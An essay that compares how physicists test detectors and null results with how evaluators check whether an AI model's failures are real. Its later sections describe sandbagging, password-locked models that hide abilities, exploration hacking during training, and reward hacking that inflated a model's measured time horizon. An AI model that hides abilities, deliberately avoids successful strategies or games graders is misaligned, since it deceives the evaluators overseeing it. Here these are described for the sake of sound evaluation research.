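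The group saw 34 single muon tracks and attributed about five to cosmic rays. They therefore expected about 29 electron showers, but found only six candidates, none of which looked much like an electron. They might have failed to recognise electrons in this chamber, so they exposed two of its sections to a beam of 400 MeV electrons (an MeV is a thousand keV) and photographed the showers, which looked quite different from the six candidates.

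This surrogate was the same kind of particle the group was looking for, in the same type of chamber. The missing electrons should have had an average energy above 400 MeV, so the test electrons were probably no easier to detect. The test showed how the chamber responded to an electron, but not whether neutrinos were arriving and interacting. The muons provided evidence that they were. When the group moved some of the shielding close to the target, leaving the pions less distance in which to decay, the rate of events fell from 1.46 to 0.3 per 10¹⁶ protons, as expected if neutrinos from those decays were making the muons.

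Even if all six candidates had been electrons, the chance of seeing so few when 29 were expected would have been less than one in a million. The group concluded that there were at least two kinds of neutrino.

### When the surrogate is a simulation

Physicists cannot always produce a physical surrogate. The Fermilab experiment E791 looked for rare decays of the D meson, a short-lived particle, into a pion and either two muons or two electrons. Nobody had ever seen one of these decays, so physicists had no sample of them to test the detector with.

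The E791 group tested the detector and the analysis separately. They found that the muon counters detected 99 ± 1% of muons, and they checked how the detector responded to electrons and pions from other, well-known processes. Then they tested the analysis by adding between two and ten simulated decays to the real data, and their fitting program found them. They found no sign of a signal in the unaltered data, so they set upper limits of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ on the share of D mesons that decay into a pion and two muons, and 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ for a pion and two electrons.

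Adding simulated decays to real data is a better test than simulating everything, because physicists have to find the signal among real background events, including any they don't understand. But simulated decays never pass through the detector, so they can't reveal a fault that the simulation leaves out. The separate measurements with real muons, electrons and pions mattered because they could reveal such a fault.

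### Signals hidden from the analysts

In all these examples, the people looking for the surrogate knew it was there. This can make the test too easy, since an analyst who expects a signal may look harder or be slower to dismiss it as noise. A blind injection avoids this by keeping the surrogate secret.

Gravitational-wave researchers already used test pulses in the 1970s, during the dispute over Joseph Weber's claimed detections. LIGO later ran such tests in secret. Its two detectors in the United States look for tiny changes in the distances between mirrors several kilometres apart. In September 2010 a few people secretly moved the mirrors to imitate a wave from two dense objects spiralling together. The other researchers found the signal, knowing that secret tests were possible but not whether this was one. They spent months analysing it and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before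 learning in March 2011 that it was a test.

The exercise tested the detectors, the software and the researchers' willingness to believe what they saw. But it started with moving the mirrors artificially, so it could not test whether a gravitational wave moves a mirror as general relativity predicts. A single success is also little evidence of sensitivity to weaker signals. To measure that sensitivity, researchers add many simulated waves of different strengths to the recorded data and count how many the software finds.

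Searches for dark matter combine several of these methods. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment, deep underground in South Dakota, monitors about seven tonnes of liquid xenon for the faint light and charge that a dark-matter particle would produce by striking a xenon nucleus. To measure how the detector responds to collisions of different energies, its researchers fire in neutrons, which also strike nuclei. A result they published in 2025 used this calibration to set an upper limit of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres on the effective target area that a proton or neutron presents to a dark-matter particle about 40 times as heavy as a proton.

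Neutrons are a good but imperfect surrogate for dark matter, because a neutron often strikes several nuclei in the xenon, whereas a dark-matter particle would almost certainly strike only one. The researchers therefore have to select the neutrons that collided only once. During the search, they also mixed fake dark-matter events into the data and did not reveal which events were fake until they had fixed the rules of the analysis. This made it harder to reject awkward events one by one, since any might have been a planted signal that the analysis should keep.

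## How evaluators show that a model's failure is real

People who evaluate AI models can use surrogate signals to test their evaluations, as physicists do to test their apparatus. They can send a correct answer to the grader, run an easy task through the harness, or look for an ability that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model. Each tests a different part of the evaluation. The checks that take the least effort should come first, because findings about the harness or the model matter little if the task is impossible.

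### A known answer for each task

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution, a known correct answer, for each task. If it passes, the task can be solved and the grader accepts a correct answer. This check is most useful in the model's test environment, with the same files, permissions and time limit, because running the solution on its author's laptop would not reveal that a file is missing from the server.

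A reference solution tests the grader on only one correct answer. CORE-Bench's grader could have accepted a solution that gave every decimal place and still rejected a model's rounded answer. The task's author may also know something that the instructions leave out, so the check is stronger if an outside expert also attempts the task from the written instructions alone. A task can also be harder for an agent than for the people who tried it. METR's examples include people relying on information that the agent can't get and websites blocking visitors that behave like bots.

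Anthropic's rule of thumb is that repeated failure, for example in 100 attempts, points to a broken task. The rule comes from a guide mainly for teams testing their own products, which suggests starting with things users already try to do. A good model can presumably do most of those, so 100 failures would be surprising. They would be much less surprising on tasks no model has ever done, which evaluators may choose when testing for dangerous abilities. The rule is still a good reason to recheck such a task, but not to dismiss the failures.

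### A known success for the harness

Next, the evaluator runs a test that should succeed, such as an easy task of the same kind. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a reference model and checking that its score is about as expected. The success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. If a model does badly even on easy tasks, poor elicitation may be the cause. An evaluator who tests only hard tasks can't make this comparison.

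A task that takes only five steps may never fill the context window, so it would not have revealed that the harness was deleting GPT-5.6 Sol's old messages. At least one task that the model is known to be able to complete should be about as long as the tasks in the test.

OpenAI asks people who test its models' abilities to run at least a Codex baseline as a "common floor". If a model scores clearly lower in the evaluator's harness than in Codex, the harness is probably limiting the model's performance. A matching score doesn't show that the harness is good enough, because the model might do better still in a specialised one.

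Missing tools are also worth checking for. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that tool errors account for at least half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. In one cybersecurity test, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing Python packages that the standard setup lacked.

The evaluator should then raise the token budget until the score levels off, but it may not level off at any affordable budget. One analysis that Kirgis and colleagues cite found that performance on cyberattack tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million. This means that going from 5 million tokens to 50 million adds as many points as going from 500,000 to 5 million. If the score keeps rising, the evaluator can report the model's performance at a budget an attacker could plausibly afford.

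Even when a score levels off as the token budget grows, the harness may be limiting it. An agent that keeps losing its record of what it has tried won't gain much from more tokens, so it helps to vary the tools and the budget together.

### Sorting the failures that remain

Failures that survive these checks can still have trivial causes, and the logs often show them. METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them:

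| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fixes the problem and reruns the task, or counts the attempt as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to improve this on practice tasks, then accepts the failures that remain |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or improves it on practice tasks and accepts the rest |

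A spurious behavioural failure should be obvious to an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject. It should also recur, mostly in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard a task is, it has a habit that training or a line of instructions might correct. If it overestimates the difficulty just as often, the problem is more likely to be poor judgement.

METR keeps the practice tasks separate from the test because a harness that is repeatedly adjusted until a model passes particular tasks may work only on those tasks. On the test itself, the evaluator fixes spurious failures and any other kinds of failure they had already decided to fix.

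Counting a spoiled attempt as a success may overstate what the model can do. Counting it this way is sensible when the ability is dangerous and the evaluator wants to be cautious, but it would be unfair in a ranking of products. A developer whose model is being tested for dangerous abilities has an interest in a low score. If the score is significantly lower after someone has excluded or repeated attempts, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

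METR described these guidelines as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation with them or tested whether the categories behave as expected. Whether a failure counts as spurious or real can also change as harnesses improve. For example, METR listed difficulty fitting everything important from a long task into the context window as a real failure, but compaction and retained reasoning have since made this easier for models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

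### What log analysis has found

Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on 50 airline tasks from tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and must follow the airline's written policy. They began with tasks that nearly every model failed and tasks that stronger models failed relatively often. The second pattern is odd if a task measures ability.

Evaluators concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. In one task, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

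Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the models' average score, the share of tasks a model completes in all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, since the average of 40.0% and 1.6% is 20.8%.

Some of this increase was inevitable, because dropping tasks that nearly every model fails raises the average whether the tasks are faulty or merely hard. But there is independent evidence that most of the 25 dropped tasks were faulty. A team at Amazon had flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of those 25, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of that work only after finishing their own.

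Reading logs by hand is slow, so they also gave the job to two AI models and compared the results with their manual review. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have thrown out 35 tasks, about a third of them sound. On this test, at least, the AI reviewers too often attributed a model's failure to a faulty task.

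AI reviewers can be much more accurate when they are asked a narrower question. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) investigated unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. In some logs, the agent declined a step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught only a few of these cases, because models refuse in many different ways.

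The researchers then had an AI model sort the logs into four categories, from no refusal to a persistent one. They checked the model on 400 samples that a researcher had labelled by hand. It chose the right category 99.0% of the time, and its F1 score for detecting any refusal was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found, and 1 is perfect. A refusal is probably easier to recognise than a faulty answer key.

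Dubois and colleagues later widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable. Evaluators need to apply that category carefully, because a model that calls a task unsolvable may be right, as it would have been about Apple's River Crossing puzzle with six pairs.

A refusal in a failed attempt did not necessarily cause the failure. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how often a suspected cause appears in failed and successful attempts. If tool errors appear in 60% of both, they probably explain little. The best test is to remove the suspected cause and run the task again.

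### Hiding an ability to see whether training finds it

If a model never uses an ability, its logs may contain no sign of it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a latent ability can look the same as an absent one from behaviour alone. Evaluators therefore sometimes train a model further on the task and test it again.

In supervised fine-tuning, evaluators give the model examples of good answers, called demonstrations, and adjust its weights (the numbers set during training) to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely.

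To test whether this recovers hidden abilities, researchers need a model with a hidden ability of known size. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to make one. The researchers trained a model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They measured the ability by the model's score with the password, then tried to recover it without the password. The hidden ability plays the same role as the carbon-14 that the Argonne physicists put in their source.

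For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. Demonstrations by a weaker model raised the locked model above the weaker model's level but often left it far below its own full performance, however many the researchers used.

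Reinforcement learning recovered most of the model's ability to write code, but this required the model to sometimes succeed without the password. The method worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics and so produced few good solutions to reinforce.

Taylor and colleagues' 2025 auditing game confirmed how effective a single demonstration can be, but also showed the limits of training. One of the sandbagging models underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks did not improve its performance on them. After the game, the researchers trained it on one of the challenges, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password had raised it by only 13.

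So about 22 of those points did not come from ability the model had learned to hide. Some may have come from ordinary ability that nobody had drawn out, but training can also teach a model new abilities. In tic-tac-toe, most of the models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

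How much this matters depends on who could misuse the model. If attackers can download it and train it themselves, an ability that appears after one demonstration is a risk wherever it came from. If they can only send it prompts, the score after training may overstate the danger.

Another method alters the model's internal state while it runs, without changing its weights. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compare a model's internal state when it answers honestly with its state when it holds back, then set the part that differs to its honest value. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning did.

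In the model studied most closely, accuracy stayed low until the change was more than halfway to the honest value, then rose steeply. Someone who went only a third of the way would have seen almost no effect and might have concluded that the model wasn't hiding anything.

The method is hard to use in practice because it needs examples of the model answering honestly. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues got these by using the password, which a real evaluator would not have. The part of the internal state that mattered depended on why the model underperformed, so a correction measured for one cause did not work for another. The method also failed on models with a different kind of lock, which disrupts the internal state again every time the model runs. Fine-tuning is still the most widely used approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions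 on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

### When training can limit what a model might do

If a model still fails after training, the failure is good evidence that it lacks the ability only under certain assumptions. Redwood Research argues that all of these have to hold:

- If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
- Holding back earns it a worse result in training than doing its best.
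- Training then removes the tendency to hold back.

The first assumption can easily fail when the set of tasks is small. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, picks five at random for training and keeps the other five for the test. If the model holds back on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task is left out of training.

A model may lose nothing by holding back if the demonstrations are worse than its own best work, or if graders can't tell the difference. Human demonstrations can also be a poor fit for a model. Redwood Research notes that agents in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to work like a person might make it worse.

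Even when training penalizes a model for holding back, there may be too few examples to remove the behavior. Reinforcement learning also strengthens only what the model tries, so a model could deliberately avoid the approach that would succeed. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Redwood Research suggests telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does.

Password-locked models give direct evidence on whether training removes underperformance, but they follow a simple rule that researchers built in. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that other models' abilities may be hidden in more complicated ways. The method also can't test for an ability that researchers don't yet know how to bring out, since they would have nothing to compare the result with.

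### An agent that fails 20 tasks

An invented example shows how these checks work together. An agent gets one attempt at each of 20 tasks that require it to find a flaw in a small web server and use the flaw to read a protected file. The agent fails all 20. By the zero-success formula, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 14%, if the test works.

The evaluator runs the reference solutions, and 18 pass. The other two fail because the protected file does not exist, so the evaluator drops those tasks. With 18 failures instead of 20, the limit rises to 15%. This makes the evidence slightly weaker statistically but much easier to believe, because the remaining tasks are known to be solvable.

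The evaluator then gives the agent an easy task that it has already solved with its developer's harness, and the agent fails. The evaluator finds in the log that their own harness cuts off long error messages. They fix this and rerun all 18 tasks, and the agent solves two. These successes refute the claim that the agent cannot do such tasks, so the evaluator can now ask only how often it succeeds and on which tasks.

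The agent had a budget of 2 million tokens. With 8 million it solves five tasks, and with 32 million it again solves five. A difference of three tasks could easily be luck, so the evaluator repeats the runs and gets similar results. The score seems to have levelled off with this harness.

Four of the 13 remaining failures are refusals. When the evaluator switches to a helpful-only version of the model, the agent solves seven tasks. In most of the other failed logs, the agent misunderstands the server's code, which looks like a real limitation.

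The agent could still be holding back, so the evaluator fine-tunes the model on demonstrations from ten older tasks of the same type. The agent now solves eight. The same training recovers nearly all of the hidden ability in a password-locked copy of the model, so the agent is unlikely to be hiding much in such a simple way, though it could be hiding something in a subtler way.

Eight out of 18 is 44%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 69%. The original limit of 14% is below that range. The formula was correct, but the limit applied to an agent that could not read its error messages, had too few tokens and sometimes refused.

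The evaluator may still want to know about the ten tasks that the agent failed in the last run. The zero-success formula doesn't apply to those failures, because the evaluator chose the tasks after seeing the agent fail them. To avoid this problem, the evaluator gives the agent 30 more attempts at each task, and the agent solves four of the tasks at least once. For each of the other six, the 30 new failures put the upper limit on the agent's success rate at about 10%.

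Finally, an outside expert solves all six tasks from the instructions alone, so the tasks are probably not broken. The evaluator can reasonably say that this agent rarely or never solves them, even with the repaired harness, the larger budget and the extra training.

### What to report when a decision depends on a failure

If a company releases a model because it failed a dangerous task, other people need to know how hard the evaluators tried to make it succeed. OpenAI's May 2026 guide proposes that standards for outside evaluators should require a report to give:

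- the claim, such as a comparison of models or an estimate of the most that one can do
- enough detail about the tasks to show what they measure
- the model, its reasoning setting, the tools, the harness and any safeguards
- the budget, including tokens, attempts, time and cost
- the elicitation methods, and how closely the test matches the claim
- how the evaluators checked for problems such as refusals and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases affected the score

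OpenAI's list is a recommendation, not a legal requirement, and the company's own models are among those tested. OpenAI also allows evaluators to leave out details for security or confidentiality. The list does not try to settle how outsiders should test a model's tendencies, so it is less help with a claim that a model *does not* do something.

METR's guidelines ask evaluators to read every test attempt that fell short of the best possible score and explain why it did. Evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to allow for later improvements. To test this declaration, METR suggests that another team try to beat the score. If that team succeeds easily, the evaluators probably didn't try hard enough.

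## When blaming the apparatus protects a false claim

In the early 1970s the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that gravitational waves were shaking his detectors about seven times a day. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing, and Weber replied that their methods were unsuited to the waves he had reported. He was wrong, although Thomson had been right to make much the same objection to Hertz's null result.

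Nobody can check every condition behind a prediction, so someone who wants to keep a failed theory can always name one that might not have held. If a later experiment meets that condition and still finds nothing, they can name another. Each objection may sound as reasonable as the ones that saved true theories, so plausibility alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Weber's aluminium bars

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that violent events in space send out gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Weber hung aluminium cylinders weighing about 1.5 tons from steel wires, hoping that a passing wave would make them ring at about 1,660 vibrations a second. Crystals attached to each cylinder turned the ringing into an electrical signal. But heat keeps the atoms of the metal moving, so each cylinder is always ringing a little.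 Physical Review Focus' *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves* explains that this constant ringing changes the cylinder's length by less than the diameter of a proton, but the expected signal was not much bigger.

Weber used two bars about 1,000 km apart, one in Maryland and one at Argonne, near Chicago, and looked for times when both signals jumped at once. To find out how many of these coincidences happened by chance, his group shifted one recording by a fraction of a second or more and counted again. The shift should remove coincidences caused by waves without changing the number that happen by chance.

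In 1969 Weber reported about two dozen coincidences in 81 days, and the following year he reported 311 in seven months. In *New Gravitational Radiation Experiments* (1973), Weber, Lee and colleagues counted 731 coincidences in 27.5 days, compared with an average of 538 when they shifted one recording in time. The excess was 193, or about seven a day.

Theorists found this hard to believe. If the waves came from our galaxy, each burst would have required converting a large fraction of a solar mass into gravitational waves. Levine and Garwin (1975) point out in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector* that, at a few bursts a day, much of the galaxy would have disappeared in about 100 million years, and it is roughly 100 times older than that. But the bursts would have required less mass if the source was unusually close or if something focused the waves on the Earth.

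### Detectors that found nothing

*No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (Physics Today, October 1973) reported two null results. Richard Garwin and James Levine at IBM had run a bar detector for 18 days, and Tony Tyson at Bell Labs had run one for three months at a lower frequency. By 1975, six experiments had failed to confirm Weber's claim.

Levine and Garwin then built a larger, 480 kg bar. To test it, they used an electric force to give it 100 small kicks at random times, as stand-ins for a real signal. Their ordinary analysis, run "blind", found 98 of the kicks. In 27 days of data from December 1973, they found nothing that differed from heat and electrical noise, except possibly one pulse.

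Each kick carried three times the bar's average thermal energy, kT. Levine and Garwin had designed the experiment to test the number and strength of the pulses Weber was claiming at the end of 1971. By 1973 Weber's group was claiming pulses of little more than kT/100, and finding 98 kicks of 3kT does little to show whether the bar could detect those. Weber also complained that IBM's first bar had a tenth the mass of his smallest working detector. This was a fair criticism of its sensitivity, but it didn't apply equally to every group.

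Weber's own detectors also had poor sensitivity. His group estimated that its pair of detectors would register 20% of pulses with energy kT, 5% at kT/10 and 1% at kT/60. Low sensitivity doesn't prove a positive result false, but it makes the claim more extravagant, because at 1%, seven detections a day would imply about 700 pulses. According to Franklin, Weber admitted that his experiments were twenty times less efficient than his critics' at finding the injected pulses.

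### Short pulses and long ones

The difference came mostly from the analysis. A bar that is already ringing is like a moving swing, which a push can speed up or slow down depending on when it comes. Physicists represent the ringing by an arrow whose length is the size of the vibration and whose direction is its phase, the point it has reached in its cycle. A pulse adds a second arrow. If the first has length A, the second has length b and the angle between them is φ, the energy changes from A² to

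A² + 2Ab cos φ + b²

in suitable units. Weber preferred a "nonlinear" analysis that looked for changes in energy. Suppose b² is a sixtieth of A². The energy can then rise by 27% or fall by 24%, but if the arrows are at right angles it rises by less than 2%, which is easy to miss. The "linear" analysis that everyone else preferred subtracts the old arrow from the new one. Apart from noise, this leaves b, whatever the angle.

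Weber accepted that the linear analysis was better at finding the test pulses, but said these were short and real gravitational waves lasted longer. He argued that the nonlinear analysis was better for long pulses. This was a sensible kind of objection to a surrogate signal.

Weber's critics tested his explanation by running the nonlinear analysis on their own data, and they found no waves. The analysis also missed their test pulses, so this null result alone was weak evidence against waves in general. But it did weaken Weber's explanation, because the method that had supposedly revealed waves in his data found none in theirs.

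The British physicist Ronald Drever tested the objection more directly by measuring how his detector responded to pulses of different shapes and lengths. It was less sensitive to long ones, as Weber had suggested. Drever then searched for long pulses with both kinds of analysis and found none.

Weber had little independent evidence that the waves were long. Linear analysis of his group's data showed no excess, and he inferred from the nonlinear method's success that the pulses must be long. But his critics disputed that success. If the excess was spurious, it was not evidence of how long gravitational waves were.

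### Problems with the positive results

The critics also looked for faults in Weber's detections. In December 1974, Physics Today printed a letter from Garwin and a reply from Weber under the title *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. Garwin described an error that David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found in Weber's computer program. The program read the data in blocks of 1,000 intervals, each a tenth of a second long. If one detector's signal jumped in the first or last interval of a block, the program wrongly matched that jump with the next one in the other detector. This error had created nearly all the "real" coincidences on a four-day tape that Douglass examined.

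Weber had also reported a modest excess of coincident signals between one of his detectors and Douglass's in Rochester. But his group had not noticed that one clock was set to Eastern Daylight Time and the other to Greenwich Mean Time, so the signals they had matched were more than four hours apart.

Garwin's most interesting objection concerned the timing of the coincidences. Weber's excess fell within a single interval of a tenth of a second, but his electronics included a filter that blurred sudden changes. Levine simulated the equipment and found that pulses hitting both bars at the same moment would have produced an excess spread over several intervals. So even strong gravitational waves should not have produced the narrow peak that Weber published.

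Levine also showed how easily a search could produce an excess without any signal. He made two streams of random numbers and divided them into 40 segments. For each segment, he tried three thresholds on each stream and kept whichever of the nine combinations gave the most coincidences. The total was 258 above the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of six standard deviations. Keeping the best combination added only about one standard deviation per segment. But over 40 segments these gains add up to 40 times the standard deviation of a single segment, while the random scatter grows only by a factor of √40, or about 6.3, so the combined excess is roughly six standard deviations.

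Weber replied that his group had corrected the programming error, that other laboratories had made larger errors in analysing the same tape, and that the corrected rate was eight a day. He added that a group in Munich and Frascati had also seen a significant number of coincidences. Garwin had quoted him as saying that when his group found no excess, "we try harder", but Weber said Garwin had misreported his remarks.

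Weber's 1973 paper, however, makes the worry about selection hard to dismiss. Weber and colleagues acknowledged in it that the coincidences were missing from some tapes and with some reasonable computer programs, and they attributed every such case to extra noise, either in a detector or from the program. They may have been right each time. But if an experimenter looks for a fault whenever the effect is missing and stops looking when it appears, chance alone will eventually produce it. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, someone who finds a reason to discard each null and tries again has a 40% chance of a false positive within ten tries.

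### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed many of these physicists during the dispute and concluded that it reflected a more general problem, which he called the experimenters' regress. The physicists needed a good detector to know whether gravitational waves were arriving in detectable numbers. But a good detector is one that gives the right result, and the right result depends on whether the waves are arriving.

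Most experiments avoid this problem because everyone knows what a successful result looks like. Collins had also studied physicists who were trying to build a new type of laser. They often struggled to make it work, but they could always tell whether it was working, because a working laser could vaporise concrete. Nobody had a comparable check for a gravitational-wave detector.

The critics calibrated with a surrogate signal, an electric pulse that pushed on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on the whole bar. Collins argues that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting this kind of calibration. He could even have rejected tests in which a nearby moving mass pulled on the bar, since that pull is ordinary gravitational attraction and not a wave.

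Collins also found that physicists judged experiments partly by the experimenter's reputation, personality, university and even nationality. Feiten objects in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that using such criteria doesn't prove that there were no scientific ones. A busy physicist may rely on a colleague's reputation because checking the work would take months.

*Experiment in Physics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) sets out Franklin's reply that the physicists made a reasoned judgment. The critics exchanged data and programs, detected the energy pulses they injected and tried Weber's preferred analysis. They also searched for the long pulses he said they were missing. Weber's group had made a programming error and matched data taken four hours apart. On the calibration, Franklin adds that one might simply argue that "a force is a force".

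I don't think this last point settles the matter for a disputed signal, because how long a force lasted affected how well each detector responded to it.

Franklin's argument is stronger when it turns to the errors in Weber's analysis. We can see that two clocks disagree by four hours, or that a filter should have blurred a narrow peak, without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. These checks therefore test the detector and the program without circular reasoning.

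They count against Weber's detections more than they support the null results, though. The best argument for the null results is probably one that Drever gave at a conference in June 1974. He had tried to reconcile all the experiments and concluded that "there is always a loophole" in any one of them. His own experiment was not very sensitive to long pulses. Two others used an analysis that could miss certain unusual waveforms, but his would have detected those. Because the loopholes differed, the experiments together closed most of them.

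Suppose four experiments each had a one-in-three chance of missing Weber's waves. The chance that all four would miss them is one in three if they all had the same weakness, but 1/81, or about 1%, if their weaknesses were independent. The real experiments were somewhere in between, since they all used metal bars.

Drever still thought it "not impossible" that all the results could fit together, so Collins is right that the null results did not force anyone to reject Weber's claim. But physicists can have good reasons for a conclusion without proof, and Collins denies saying that the critics were irrational. In a joint 2016 paper, Franklin and Collins agreed that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component, and they now disagree mainly about historical method and what particular physicists intended.

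LIGO detected gravitational waves nearly five decades after Weber's first announcement, according to Science News' *In 1968, scientists thought they were close to detecting gravity waves*, but this doesn't support Weber's result. His critics were testing whether strong waves were hitting the bars several times a day, and a null result there is compatible with much weaker waves.

### Cold fusion and the missing deuterium

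In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a laboratory cell at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium. The deuterium entered a palladium electrode, and the cell seemed to give off more heat than the electricity and any known chemical reaction could supply. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result and failed.

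Supporters replied that the palladium in the failed cells held too little deuterium. Michael McKubre's group at SRI International reported that the extra heat appeared only when the metal held about nine deuterium atoms for every ten palladium atoms, a "loading" of roughly 0.9. This objection to the early failures was reasonable, because such a high loading is hard to reach and many of the cells had probably fallen short. Experimenters can also measure loading without measuring heat, for example from the palladium's electrical resistance.

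But supporters named other conditions, including a minimum current and a long wait before the heat began, so they could easily find one that a failed cell had not met. More deuterium also could not explain the lack of neutrons. Ordinary deuterium fusion that produced one watt of heat would release nearly a trillion neutrons a second, which would be hard to overlook. Supporters therefore had to propose an unknown kind of fusion that produced heat with very few neutrons.

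Google later funded a new investigation. It involved about 30 researchers from the University of British Columbia, Google and three other institutions, according to the university's *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion* (2019). They reported no evidence of the effect in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), a progress report in Nature.

The team tried to reach the loading that supporters considered necessary, but could not make stable samples at the highest concentrations. It also built calorimeters, which measure heat, to study how heat could enter or leave a cell unnoticed, because a small error in the heat balance can look like extra energy. Physics World reports that the team used the calorimeters to test a separate claim about nickel powder heated in hydrogen, and found no evidence of excess heat in any of 420 samples.

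The nickel result is therefore a stronger null than the palladium one. The team could not hold palladium at the highest loadings, so it could not fully test the claim that cold fusion happens at those loadings. Supporters could still object that the loading was too low, but that objection is not evidence for cold fusion. After 30 years, they still had no procedure that a sceptic could use to load the palladium and reliably observe the heat.

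In August 2025, some of the same researchers reported that loading can affect fusion in a very different device. Their Thunderbird Reactor fires deuterium ions into a palladium target, where some fuse with deuterium already in the metal. When the team used an electrochemical cell to load more deuterium into the other side of the target, the fusion rate rose by 15% (*The Thunderbird Reactor*). The device uses far more energy than it produces, according to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025).

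The fusion here comes from high-energy collisions, so the result does not vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, as Philip Ball points out in The New World. It is still an example of a useful claim about loading, because the researchers started with a fusion rate they could measure, changed the loading and saw the rate change.

### Three tests for an objection

These cases suggest three questions to ask when someone blames the apparatus for a null result. Did they name the condition before they knew the result? Can anyone measure whether it was met without looking for the disputed effect? Does the effect appear when the condition is met?

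| Objection | Named in advance? | Measurable separately? | When the condition was met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gas in Hertz's tube removed the electric field | Before Thomson published the deflection | Yes, from the charge leaking through the gas | The rays bent |
| The ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's reasoning | No | Yes, from what the harness sent | The score nearly tripled |
| Weber's critics used an analysis unsuited to long pulses | No | Only in part | Drever found no long pulses |
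| Cold-fusion cells held too little deuterium | Not before the first failures | Yes, from the loading | Supporters reported heat, but others could not reliably repeat it |

The first test is the least strict. OpenAI looked for a fault in the ARC-AGI-3 harness only after its model had done badly, and the fault was real. People often discover a precondition because an experiment fails. But an objection invented to explain one null result has not yet predicted anything, so it needs support from the next experiment. Whoever raises it should say before that experiment what result would make them give it up.

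The second test guards against the regress by requiring evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed result. Anyone can check whether a detector was too insensitive to long pulses by injecting some. But someone who argues that the waves must have been long because only their analysis finds them is relying on the detections in dispute. The worst objections treat the null result itself as proof that the condition failed.

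Passing the second test doesn't make the underlying claim true. It was fair to ask whether the early analyses could have hidden the 17-keV neutrino, but the particle did not exist.

The third test is usually decisive, but the change that meets the condition must not create the effect by itself. A harness that replays human moves, for example, does create the effect by itself. If the condition is met and the effect still does not appear, the objection has failed, and adding a new condition at that point should count against the theory.

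### Checking successes as well as failures

An evaluator can unintentionally protect a false claim by checking failures more carefully than successes. Suppose a model appears to succeed in 50 attempts out of 100. In five of the failures, the grader rejected a correct answer, and in five of the successes, it accepted a wrong one. The correct score is still 50. An evaluator who reads only the failures will raise the score to 55, even though each correction is justified.

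The error can be much larger when models reward hack, which means getting credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader instead of doing the work. METR found a good deal of this when it measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the successes and METR stopped counting those gained by reward hacking.

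METR now checks for both spurious failures and spurious successes. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fixes spurious failures on practice tasks, then runs each test task six times. AI models, keyword searches and people flag attempts that may involve reward hacking, and several reviewers decide how to score them.

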